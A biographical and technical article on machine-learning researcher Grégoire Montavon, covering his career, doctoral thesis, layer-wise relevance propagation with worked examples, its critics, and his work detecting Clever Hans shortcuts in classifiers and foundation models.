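# Grégoire Montavon: career and work on explaining neural networks

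## Education, doctoral thesis and academic posts

Grégoire Montavon is a machine-learning researcher and a professor at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. He leads a research group on explainable machine learning in medicine there and at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, a research institute at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) with the Charité as partner. Much of his work is on finding out what a neural network bases its predictions on. He is one of the developers of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a prediction back to the inputs that contributed to it.

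A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. A deep network has several such layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are that layer's representation of the input. Because there are thousands or millions of weights, nobody can tell from them alone why the network labelled a particular photograph as it did.

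Explainable AI (XAI) methods show what a machine-learning model bases its predictions on. Attribution, the kind most important in Montavon's work, divides the model's output among the input features and gives each feature a score for its contribution, called its relevance. In an image the features are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap. The Fraunhofer HHI web page of Wojciech Samek, one of Montavon's closest collaborators, gives the example of a picture that a network classifies as "rooster", where the relevance falls on the bird's red comb and wattle. This result is reassuring, but the network could have relied on something else. In *Understanding the Decisions of Deep Neural Networks*, a talk for the Dresden and Leipzig AI centre ScaDS.AI, Montavon argued that accuracy is not enough, since a model may have learned relations that are only artefacts of data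 collection.

### Career

Montavon received a master's degree in communication systems from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in 2009, according to his BIFOLD profile page. He then did his doctorate at TU Berlin under Klaus-Robert Müller. A Nokia scholarship paid for the first year, TU Berlin then extended it as a research stipend, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the second part. He defended his thesis on 29 October 2013 before a committee chaired by Manfred Opper. The examiners were Müller and two researchers well known for their work on training neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou.

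Montavon's official profiles do not date his postdoctoral appointments, but a BIFOLD news item from February 2021 still refers to him as "Dr." Montavon of TU Berlin. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon* lists him as guest professor from 2022 to 2025, and now among the former members of its working group on artificial intelligence and machine learning. He taught a seminar there on using XAI to extract insights from large datasets in biomedicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. The course listing, Freie Universität Berlin's *Explainable AI for Data Science*, gives 21 October 2022 as the first meeting, and the seminar was still on the university's timetable in the winter of 2024/25.

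During the guest professorship he also led a BIFOLD junior research group, with its office in the same university's computer science institute. The group's page, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, lists five doctoral researchers and describes two plans for future work. One was to use XAI to determine which data a network can handle on its own and which require human intervention. The other was to model complex real-world systems with a network and identify the parts that one could act on. According to BIFOLD's *Establish your own team*, such groups receive five years of funding, comparable to a European Research Council starting grant. BIFOLD gives no starting date for Montavon's group and no longer includes it in its list of current groups.

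On 1 April 2025 Montavon took up his current post, a BIFOLD professorship at the Charité. BIFOLD announced it as one of several professorships it plans there. His new group is based at the German Heart Center of the Charité and works on explanations that medical experts can use.

### The doctoral thesis

Montavon's doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), is about how a deep network distributes its work over its layers, and why training so often fails to make good use of the deeper ones. The usual measure of a network, its error at the output, does not locate the layer at which something went wrong, so Montavon set out to measure every layer separately. He credits Müller with this idea in the acknowledgements. The thesis predates LRP and contains no heatmaps.

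Montavon uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of any two data points. He builds one for each layer by running x and x′ through the network up to that layer and comparing their representations with a Gaussian kernel, whose score falls as the distance between them grows. For n data points, this gives an n × n table of similarities. The table's eigenvectors, sorted by decreasing eigenvalue, are its kernel principal components u₁, …, uₙ. Each component assigns one number to every data point. The leading components vary slowly across the data, and later ones capture increasingly fine detail.

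Only now do the labels come in, that is, the correct answers for the n data points. Mikio Braun and colleagues had found in 2008 that, for reasonably smooth problems, a limited number of leading components contain the information about the labels and the remainder contain essentially noise. So one projects the vector of labels y onto each component, Zᵢ = uᵢ · y, and adds up what the first d components leave unexplained:

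e(d) = Σ Zᵢ², summed over all i > d

This error curve drops steeply while the components hold signal, then declines slowly and almost in a straight line, because each further component removes about the same small amount of noise. The value of d at the bend is the dimensionality of the problem at that layer, and the slope of the straight part is its noise. A layer where both are low has made the problem easy. More labelled examples will help if the dimensionality is high and the noise is low, but if the dimensionality is low and the noise is high, they will not help and one needs a finer-grained kernel.

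"Noise" here means anything too fine for the Gaussian kernel, which reliably captures only coarser structure from a finite sample. This includes real structure that a later layer might still bring out. Montavon acknowledges this in the thesis and treats the kernel as a proxy.

Montavon first applied the analysis to ordinary backpropagation networks, in which training sends the output error backwards through the layers to correct the weights. To explain why this would divide the work among the layers, he considered a chain of single units whose output is w_L · … · w₁ · x. The correction to each weight is proportional to the product of all the other weights. The smallest weight therefore gets the largest correction, and over time the weights tend towards equal size. If large networks behave in the same way, noise and dimensionality should fall gradually from layer to layer.

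Montavon analysed networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, using 1,000 test images from near the boundary between classes. Dimensionality decreased layer by layer, and noise generally did too. In a harder version of the data, with a fainter, unrelated digit laid over each image, the error curve became almost straight after about 100 dimensions, which made the noise visible, and its slope decreased from layer to layer. Networks built from rectifiers (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) were a partial exception, since they removed little further noise after the first layer.

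The more original finding is that when training is noisy, the first layer does most of the discrimination and the deeper layers do little more than transmit the result. Montavon saw this with three kinds of disturbance: updating the weights after every single example, adding a constant offset of 3 to the activations so that the optimisation problem became badly conditioned, and injecting random noise into the error signal. He calls the effect early discrimination and explains it by analogy with a noisy communication channel. If every layer adds noise, it is safest to extract the few numbers that matter immediately and encode them redundantly from there on. However, the network then only roughly approximates a function that requires several layers. The effect was weaker in convolutional networks, whose early layers can only detect local patterns, and in networks with wider layers or a good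 starting point from prior training without labels.

The following chapter covers deep Boltzmann machines, which learn from data without labels. They consist of binary units with two-way connections, and they assign a probability to every joint state of the units. Training adjusts the weights until the probable states resemble the data. Because training uses no class labels, it is not obvious that the top layer should help tell classes apart. Montavon studied this question in toy machines where one unit stands in for 25 binary ones, so that four units have 456,976 possible states instead of about 10³⁰. This allowed him to compute everything exactly, and he found that the top unit indicated which cluster of data an input belonged to.

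He then trained machines with layers of 1600, 800, 400 and 200 units on handwritten digits, handwritten characters and spoken words, and the kernel analysis confirmed the prediction. Higher layers needed fewer components to reach a given accuracy, and on the digits noise stayed low. However, when he tested a machine on classes absent from its training data, such as digits after training on letters, the top layer did poorly if the machine used feedback from higher to lower layers. In stacks of simpler Boltzmann machines, trained one on top of another, every second layer tended to resemble the input again, so abstraction built up slowly.

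Here too, learning noise effectively excluded the deeper layers from training. One remedy, from Montavon and Müller's earlier work, is to subtract each unit's average activation. This makes the optimisation better conditioned, and it gave a top layer with much less noise.

### Predicting the energies of molecules

The last main chapter applies neural networks to quantum chemistry and is also based on joint papers, with Katja Hansen, Matthias Rupp, Anatole von Lilienfeld and others. The task is to predict a molecule's atomization energy, the energy needed to separate it into its atoms, from the positions and charges of its nuclei. Established methods calculate such properties from the laws of physics, which takes a lot of computation for each molecule. Montavon and his co-authors wanted a model that learns to predict the results from examples.

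Rupp and colleagues had proposed describing a molecule by its Coulomb matrix, a table with a term for each atom on the diagonal and the electrostatic repulsion between each pair of nuclei off the diagonal. Moving or rotating the molecule leaves the table unchanged, but renumbering the atoms changes it, even though the energy stays the same. The atoms can be sorted by a fixed rule, but Montavon and his colleagues added random noise to the sorting, so that each molecule produced many differently ordered matrices, all with the same correct energy. They also replaced each matrix entry with a series of near-binary values, because the energies span a range about a hundred times larger than the error of the best models, and a network has trouble with such a wide range.

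The data set contained 7,165 small molecules, and each round used four fifths of them for training. Montavon reports the following mean absolute errors, in kilocalories per mole.

| Method | Sorted matrices | Randomly ordered matrices |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Linear regression | 20.72 | – |
| Kernel regression, Gaussian | 8.57 | 6.76 |
| Kernel regression, Laplacian | 4.28 | 3.07 |
| Deep network | 11.82 | 3.51 |

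Always guessing the average energy gives an error of 179, so the deep network did very well. Regression with a Laplacian kernel, which compares matrices by the sum of their absolute differences, was slightly more accurate. The network depended heavily on the extra orderings, which cut its error by about 70 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the Laplacian kernel. This comparison is not quite even, because the kernel methods could handle only eight orderings per molecule, while the network could be given an unlimited number. The target energies come from density functional theory, an approximate physical method, so the errors measure agreement with that method rather than with measured energies.

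A version of the network with 14 outputs predicted other electronic properties as well, in roughly a tenth of a second per molecule.

### From measuring layers to explaining predictions

The kernel analysis assigns a noise level and a dimensionality to a whole layer over a whole dataset. It doesn't explain individual predictions, such as which part of a molecule accounts for its predicted energy or which strokes led to a digit's classification. Montavon turned to that question during a DFG project that lists the thesis among its publications.

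*Learning Concepts in Deep Networks*, the project's final DFG report, states that the analysis worked for small and mid-scale models but may fail to identify all the properties of a high-dimensional representation. It attributes this to the curse of dimensionality. As dimensions are added, a fixed number of data points covers the space more thinly, and a similarity score based on distance becomes less informative. The project therefore analysed one neighbourhood at a time. For a chosen point ξ, the local kernel is k(ξ, x) · k(x, x′) · k(x′, ξ), so two data points count as similar only if they are close to each other and to ξ. This version proved useful for estimating how uncertain a kernel model's predictions are.

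The DFG report, though, attributes the new direction to a change in the field. When the project began, deep-learning research was mainly about learning representations without labels, using models such as Boltzmann machines. Then large networks trained on graphics processors made what the report calls "stunning progress" and became the main approach to image recognition and language processing. In his thesis, Montavon had expected learning noise to grow with the size of the data and become a serious obstacle. The success of the large networks does not disprove the existence of early discrimination, but the pressing problem was now to explain how deep networks worked, which hardly anyone could do. The second part of the project therefore focused on insights that a human can interpret, and produced LRP and then deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that supports LRP.

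### Collaborators, books and awards

Müller has been professor of computer science at TU Berlin since 2006, according to IEEE EMBS's *Klaus-Robert Muller*, and co-directs BIFOLD. He trained as a physicist, supervised Montavon's doctorate and co-wrote most of the work described so far. Wojciech Samek received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014 and is a professor there. He also jointly heads the artificial intelligence department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. Müller and Samek led the team that developed LRP in 2015, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*.

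Sebastian Lapuschkin, also of Fraunhofer HHI, is the first author of the 2015 paper that introduced the method. He published the paper under the name Sebastian Bach and later led the work on a software toolbox for the method. Alexander Binder, the second author, was another doctoral student of Müller's and took his degree in the same year as Montavon. After posts in Oslo and Singapore, he became professor of multimodal machine learning at Leipzig in 2025, according to ScaDS.AI's *Explaining the Black Box* (2025). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of the field by Samek, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), lists Montavon as third of the 2015 paper's six authors. The fourth is Frederick Klauschen, with whom Montavon still publishes on cancer.

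Montavon co-edited the second edition of *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (2012), a collection of practical advice on training, with Genevieve Orr and Müller. He also co-edited *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019) with Samek, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Müller. Its chapters include an overview of LRP by the Berlin group and a comparison of explanation methods that Montavon wrote alone, both cited in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle, Lederer et al., 2020).

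BIFOLD lists four awards for Montavon. He received the Dimitris N. Chorafas Award in 2013, the year of his doctorate. The other three were for joint papers. *Pattern Recognition* gave its 2020 best paper award to the article on deep Taylor decomposition by Montavon, Lapuschkin, Binder, Samek and Müller. *Digital Signal Processing* honoured a paper by Montavon, Samek and Müller in 2022. In 2025, the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence gave its best paper award to Simon Letzgus, Müller and Montavon for a method of explaining models that predict quantities.

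## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs: layer-wise relevance propagation

By 2015 neural networks could sort photographs into a thousand classes, but they returned only a score for each class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, PLOS ONE, July 2015) introduced LRP, a method for working out how much each pixel in an image contributed for or against the result. The team applied it to neural networks and to "bag of words" models, which describe an image by the small local patterns in it. Both were then common in image recognition. LRP requires neither retraining nor images in which someone has outlined the objects, so the team could also use it on a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

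According to the paper's author-contribution statement, Montavon was one of four authors who conceived the theoretical framework. He also helped design and run the experiments, write the text and prepare the figures. He and Bach wrote the code for the experiments on handwritten digits.

An older method, sensitivity analysis, scores a pixel by how much a slight change in it affects the output. For a model that adds up weighted pixels, that score is the squared weight, regardless of the image. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues instead that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the model reacts to it. LRP therefore uses both the weight and the activation.

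### The propagation rules

LRP starts from an ordinary prediction. The output score becomes the relevance of the output neuron, and each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed into it. Neuron i receives a share of neuron k's relevance in proportion to its activation aᵢ times the weight wᵢₖ of the connection between them:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Neuron i's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. The shares a neuron passes down add up to its relevance, so every layer has the same total, and the relevance of the pixels adds up to the output score. Bach and colleagues made this property, called conservation, the defining constraint of LRP and left the exact rule open. Conservation alone rules out very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*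 that spreading the output evenly over all pixels would satisfy it, as would assigning everything to the first pixel.

A small network shows how the rule works. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden rectifier units (ReLU for short):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output has 5 units of relevance, of which h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives 2. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, so they receive 1 and 2 units of its relevance. They contributed +2 and −1 to h₂, which add up to 1, so x₁ receives 2 · 2/1 = 4 and x₂ receives 2 · (−1)/1 = −2. In total, x₁ receives 1 + 4 = 5 and x₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0.

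The shares from h₂ are larger than the relevance being distributed, because its positive and negative contributions partly cancel and leave a small denominator. If the contributions had been 1 and −0.99, the shares would have been 200 and −198. For ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit this observation to Shrikumar and colleagues. In the example, the gradient is 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which gives the same relevances of 5 and 0. Gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, which makes heatmaps from the basic rule noisy too.

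The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator to keep it away from zero. A neuron whose inputs add up to z then passes on only the fraction |z|/(|z| + ε) of its relevance, so neurons whose inputs nearly cancel lose the largest share. Conservation therefore no longer holds exactly. With ε = 1 on the first layer of the example, the inputs get 2.75 and 0.5, and 1.75 of the original 5 units disappear. On the ImageNet network, Bach and colleagues found that a large ε made the heatmaps coarser and removed much of the negative relevance.

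The gamma rule, from the Berlin group's 2019 overview of LRP, reduces the cancellation without losing relevance. It replaces each weight w by w + γ · max(0, w), so that positive contributions count for more. With γ = 1 on the first layer, the positive weights double. The relevance of h₁ still splits into 1 and 2, but the contributions to h₂ become 4 and −1, so its relevance splits into 2.67 and −0.67. The inputs receive 3.67 and 1.33, which again add up to 5.

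The gamma rule's answer is not obviously better. If x₂ is set to 0, h₁ falls to 1, h₂ rises to 2 and the output is still 5, so zero is the right relevance for x₂ if the question is what would happen without it. The gamma rule gives x₂ credit for supporting h₁ and partly discounts its inhibition of h₂. The main reason to use the rule is that in large networks, thousands of near-cancellations can dominate the heatmap.

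Bach and colleagues tested their heatmaps by inverting pixels in images of handwritten digits, a method called pixel flipping. The score for the correct digit dropped quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. In images of a 3, they also flipped the pixels that counted against an 8, and the network eventually classified the 3s as 8s. Results on photographs were more mixed. For a tabby cat, some relevance fell on the road under the animal, which has a colour and texture similar to the cat's fur, and two pictures of toilet paper gave uninformative heatmaps.

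The authors acknowledged that they had no analytical justification for making relevance proportional to activation times weight, and they called the rules heuristic.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon took up this problem as first author of the deep Taylor paper, whose 2017 journal version later won the *Pattern Recognition* award. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point x̃ by its value and gradient there:

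f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

If x̃ is a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum add up to the network's output, apart from the approximation error. Each term can then serve as the relevance of one pixel. A good root point differs from the image only in what the network detected. For a photograph of a building, Montavon and colleagues imagine the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

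Finding such an image for a whole deep network takes a slow search that may fail. They therefore expand the relevance of each neuron separately, as a function of the layer below, where one can calculate root points directly. In the example, the relevance of h₂ is 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and every point on the line 2x₁ = 0.5x₂ is a root. On the active side of this line, the gradient is 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The root (0.5, 2) differs from the input only in x₁, by 0.5, so x₁ receives 4 · 0.5 = 2 and x₂ receives nothing. With the root (0, 0), x₁ receives 4 · 1 = 4 and x₂ receives −1 · 2 = −2, as under the basic rule.

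Each way of choosing root points therefore gives a propagation rule. Montavon and colleagues chose root points according to the values the inputs can take. When inputs can be any number, they use the nearest root, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights (the w² rule). Activations after a rectifier cannot be negative, so they search for a root by lowering only the inputs with positive weights. Relevance then goes only to positive contributions (the z⁺ rule), as it does under the gamma rule when γ is very large. A third rule, zᴮ, is for pixels and accounts for the darkest and brightest values allowed.

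Applied to the first layer of the example, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Root point for h₂ | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Basic | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| w² | (0.53, 2.12) | 3.38 | 1.62 |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 2 |

In their first experiment, Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on images of two digits side by side. It had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 and ignore a distractor from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. An ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the relevance, and the zᴮ heatmaps covered the target digit completely, though they were somewhat blurred.

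In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it, and its exact formula is unknown. To use the same rules there, Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance equals the neuron's activation times a positive constant. This assumption means the user doesn't have to train an extra model, but it is one of the points critics attacked.

### Randomisation tests and the choice of root points

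*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either progressively through the layers or in a single layer, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. If a method's heatmaps hardly change, they depend little on what the network learned, and the method is of little use for debugging a model.

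In 2020 Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf found that several LRP rules had this defect. Sixt and Landgraf recount that the heatmaps stayed the same when the last layer was random and when the explanation was for a different class. This happens because rules such as z⁺ multiply the relevance at every layer by a matrix of non-negative numbers. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns any starting relevance into a multiple of one fixed pattern. The upper layers can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, and the usual rescaling for display removes that difference.

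Users of LRP can reduce the problem by mixing rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, including Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, reported in 2020 that heatmaps do vary with the class when z⁺ is used in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them. Sixt and Landgraf consider this a partial remedy. They argue that if the convolutional layers end in an 8 × 8 grid, the layers above can only strengthen or weaken the 64 cells of an otherwise fixed heatmap.

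Sixt and Landgraf's own paper is about the theory. Both worked at Freie Universität Berlin, where Montavon became guest professor the same year. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and its gradient is constant within each one. The Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point is in the same region as the input, but the LRP rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf checked 1,000 inputs on a small random network with three layers. The theory requires every root point to have the same gradient as the input, but under the gamma rule only about 39 per cent did.

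They then consider what happens when the root points are valid. If the root point stays constant throughout a region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, although the method was meant to be more stable than the gradient. If the root point moves with the input, its rate of change enters the calculation for the layer below. The theory places no limit on this rate, so a suitable choice can produce any heatmap. "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient," they write. The table above shows this freedom in a milder form. All four rules conserve relevance and each corresponds to a root point, yet the share of x₂ ranges from nothing to 40 per cent.

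Sixt and Landgraf also re-examined a result that seemed to favour LRP. Arras, Osman and Samek had tested a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that z⁺ heatmaps were particularly good at highlighting the object each question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.47 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps highlighted the right object, and the highlighted area changed with the question. But the heatmap for a wrong answer looked just like the one for the right answer, so it did not show why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube".

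*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also from 2022, by Binder, Weber and colleagues including Montavon, responds to the randomisation tests. It starts from a contradiction between two ways of ranking explanation methods. Occlusion tests blur the regions that a heatmap marks as most relevant and measure how far the class score falls. Several variants of LRP clearly beat gradient-based methods on these tests, but gradient-based methods do better on tests that randomise the weights.

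Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps. It uses a similarity index to compare heatmaps, and the index depends on their covariance, meaning whether they are high and low in the same places. Two unrelated noise patterns have no covariance, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an undeserved advantage.

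Heatmaps can also change little after partial randomisation because part of the original network remains. Binder and colleagues took VGG-16, a standard image network, kept everything up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. The heatmaps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golfer's ball and flagstick, but not the lake or the grass. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the lake, no layer above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to contribute most to the next layer, whatever its weights. By their formula, if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution only about 3 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising that layer may barely alter the output, so a faithful heatmap should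 barely change either.

The results of these tests also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images containing several objects and trained models to label one of them. There, even guided backpropagation, which did poorly in the original tests, produced clearly different heatmaps for trained and random models.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Their case against such rankings is strong, but it does not justify a rule whose heatmap is the same for every class, since that rule also fails the yes-or-no version of the test. It also does not answer the objection about root points, which concerns how the rules are derived. That objection undermines the claim that deep Taylor decomposition makes LRP trustworthy, though individual rules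 may still give useful heatmaps. Experiments have to settle whether they do, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect test, because the altered images are partly implausible. In their VGG-16 experiment, a half-random network still produced a heatmap that looked like a sensible fish, so judging heatmaps by eye is a poor way to tell whether the upper layers have learned anything.

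### Newer architectures and paths through the network

The basic rule applies to neurons that add up their inputs. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for sequences such as text, also multiply signals by gates, values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a signal passes. For these multiplications, Arras, Montavon and others gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* also lists extensions to k-means, which sorts data into clusters, and to one-class support vector machines.

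Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, rely heavily on such products because their attention mechanism multiplies signals by weights that the network computes from the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022), by Ali and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller, adapts LRP with the aim of restoring conservation. AttnLRP (2024), by Achtibat and colleagues, including Lapuschkin and Samek, is another version of LRP for transformers.

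Other work with Montavon divides relevance more finely. Schnake and colleagues' method for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, assigns relevance to walks, or paths through the network with one neuron in each layer. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this idea, and Montavon contributed to its conception and methodology. The theory scales the relevance of all walks to add up to 1 and defines the relevance of any set of neurons as the sum over the walks that pass through that set. Relevance is then calculated much like a joint probability, except that it can be negative.

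In the small network above, the basic rule gives the walks from x₁ a relevance of 0.2 through h₁ and 0.8 through h₂. The walks from x₂ have a relevance of 0.4 through h₁ and −0.4 through h₂. They show two substantial effects that cancel out to give x₂ its total relevance of zero.

Xiong and colleagues tested the theory on a small digit-recognition network with two hidden layers. They took pairs of neurons, one from each layer, and removed each neuron separately and then both to measure how much of the output depended on the two together. A pair's joint relevance correlated with this effect at 0.947, compared with 0.457 for the sum of the two neurons' ordinary LRP scores. The sum is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to capture interactions. The correlation for joint relevance fell to 0.447 when the walks also included the input pixels. The other tests used VGG-16 and a toy recurrent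 network, and none used a transformer. The framework works with any rule that can be normalised in this way, so users must still choose how each neuron divides its relevance.

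## Finding models that are right for the wrong reason

Relevance scores can expose a model that gives the right answer for a wrong reason. Machine-learning researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to cues his trainer unknowingly gave through body language. A model does something similar when it uses a feature that only happens to occur with the answer in its data.

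Test accuracy usually cannot reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason, because the test images come from the same pool as the training images and contain the same coincidences. Suppose that 98 per cent of the pictures in one class have a watermark and 98 per cent of those in the other do not. A model that looks only at the watermark is right 98 per cent of the time. Averaged over the four groups (each class with and without the watermark), its accuracy is only 50 per cent, because it gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. But calculating that average requires knowing about the watermark first.

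### Horse pictures with a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a much-cited example. Montavon was fourth of the six authors. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers did very well on horses. The LRP heatmaps for a deep network highlighted the horse and rider. Those for a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

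Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, so the team also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, so a person has to examine only a few groups. The horse pictures fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in portrait-format pictures, and the tag in landscape-format ones.

SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network required square inputs, so the team had padded the edges of the photographs. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

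### Models trained without labels

The horse classifier performed a single task, but many models now build on a foundation model, a large model that others reuse for their own tasks. Foundation models usually learn their representations without task-specific labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), with Montavon as last author, examined several of them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025 under a new title.

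Ordinary LRP starts from the score for a class, which these models do not have. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why a model treats two images as similar. They measured similarity by the dot product of the two representations, which multiplies each neuron's activations for the two images and adds up the results. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, traces both activations back to their images and multiplies the relevances, so each pair of image regions gets a score. For example, a neuron with activations of 2 and 3 contributes 6 to the similarity. If printed text accounts for 1.5 of the 2 and for 2 of the 3, the pair of texts receives 1.5 · 2 = 3, or half of the neuron's contribution.

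The medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to radiology. The team combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which were positive. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative ones. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar because of text-like annotations on the images.

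The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 40 per cent amounts to ten errors. The training data would also have made such errors more likely even without PubMedCLIP. All the positive images came from GitHub, but only 168 of the 2,720 negative ones did, so anything typical of the GitHub collection predicted COVID-19.

The tests on ordinary photographs are cleaner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish on representations from CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of the pictures. On the fish pictures, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish. The team then added the logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy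 in per cent.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, repaired | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two differently cropped versions of one picture, and they can do this using only a person in the middle of the picture. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces in the pictures are useful clues.

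A classifier built on such a model receives only the model's representation of an image. If a shared logo gives two different trucks nearly the same representation, the classifier will tend to give them the same label. Its developers can train it to pay less attention to text, but they cannot recover details of the fish that the representation has lost. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* says that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP in this way, and calls such foundation models a "single point of failure". Montavon argues there that researchers need to re-examine the unsupervised training these models depend on. A later analysis of several CLIP variants, *From What to How* (2025), also found components that respond to typography and dataset artefacts. In its case study on skin lesions, a classifier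 built on image representations amplified hidden shortcuts.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a different artefact in anomaly detection, which factories use to spot defective products. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its distance from the most similar images of defect-free products. To explain the scores, they inserted a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine detail separately. LRP assigned much of the relevance to very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

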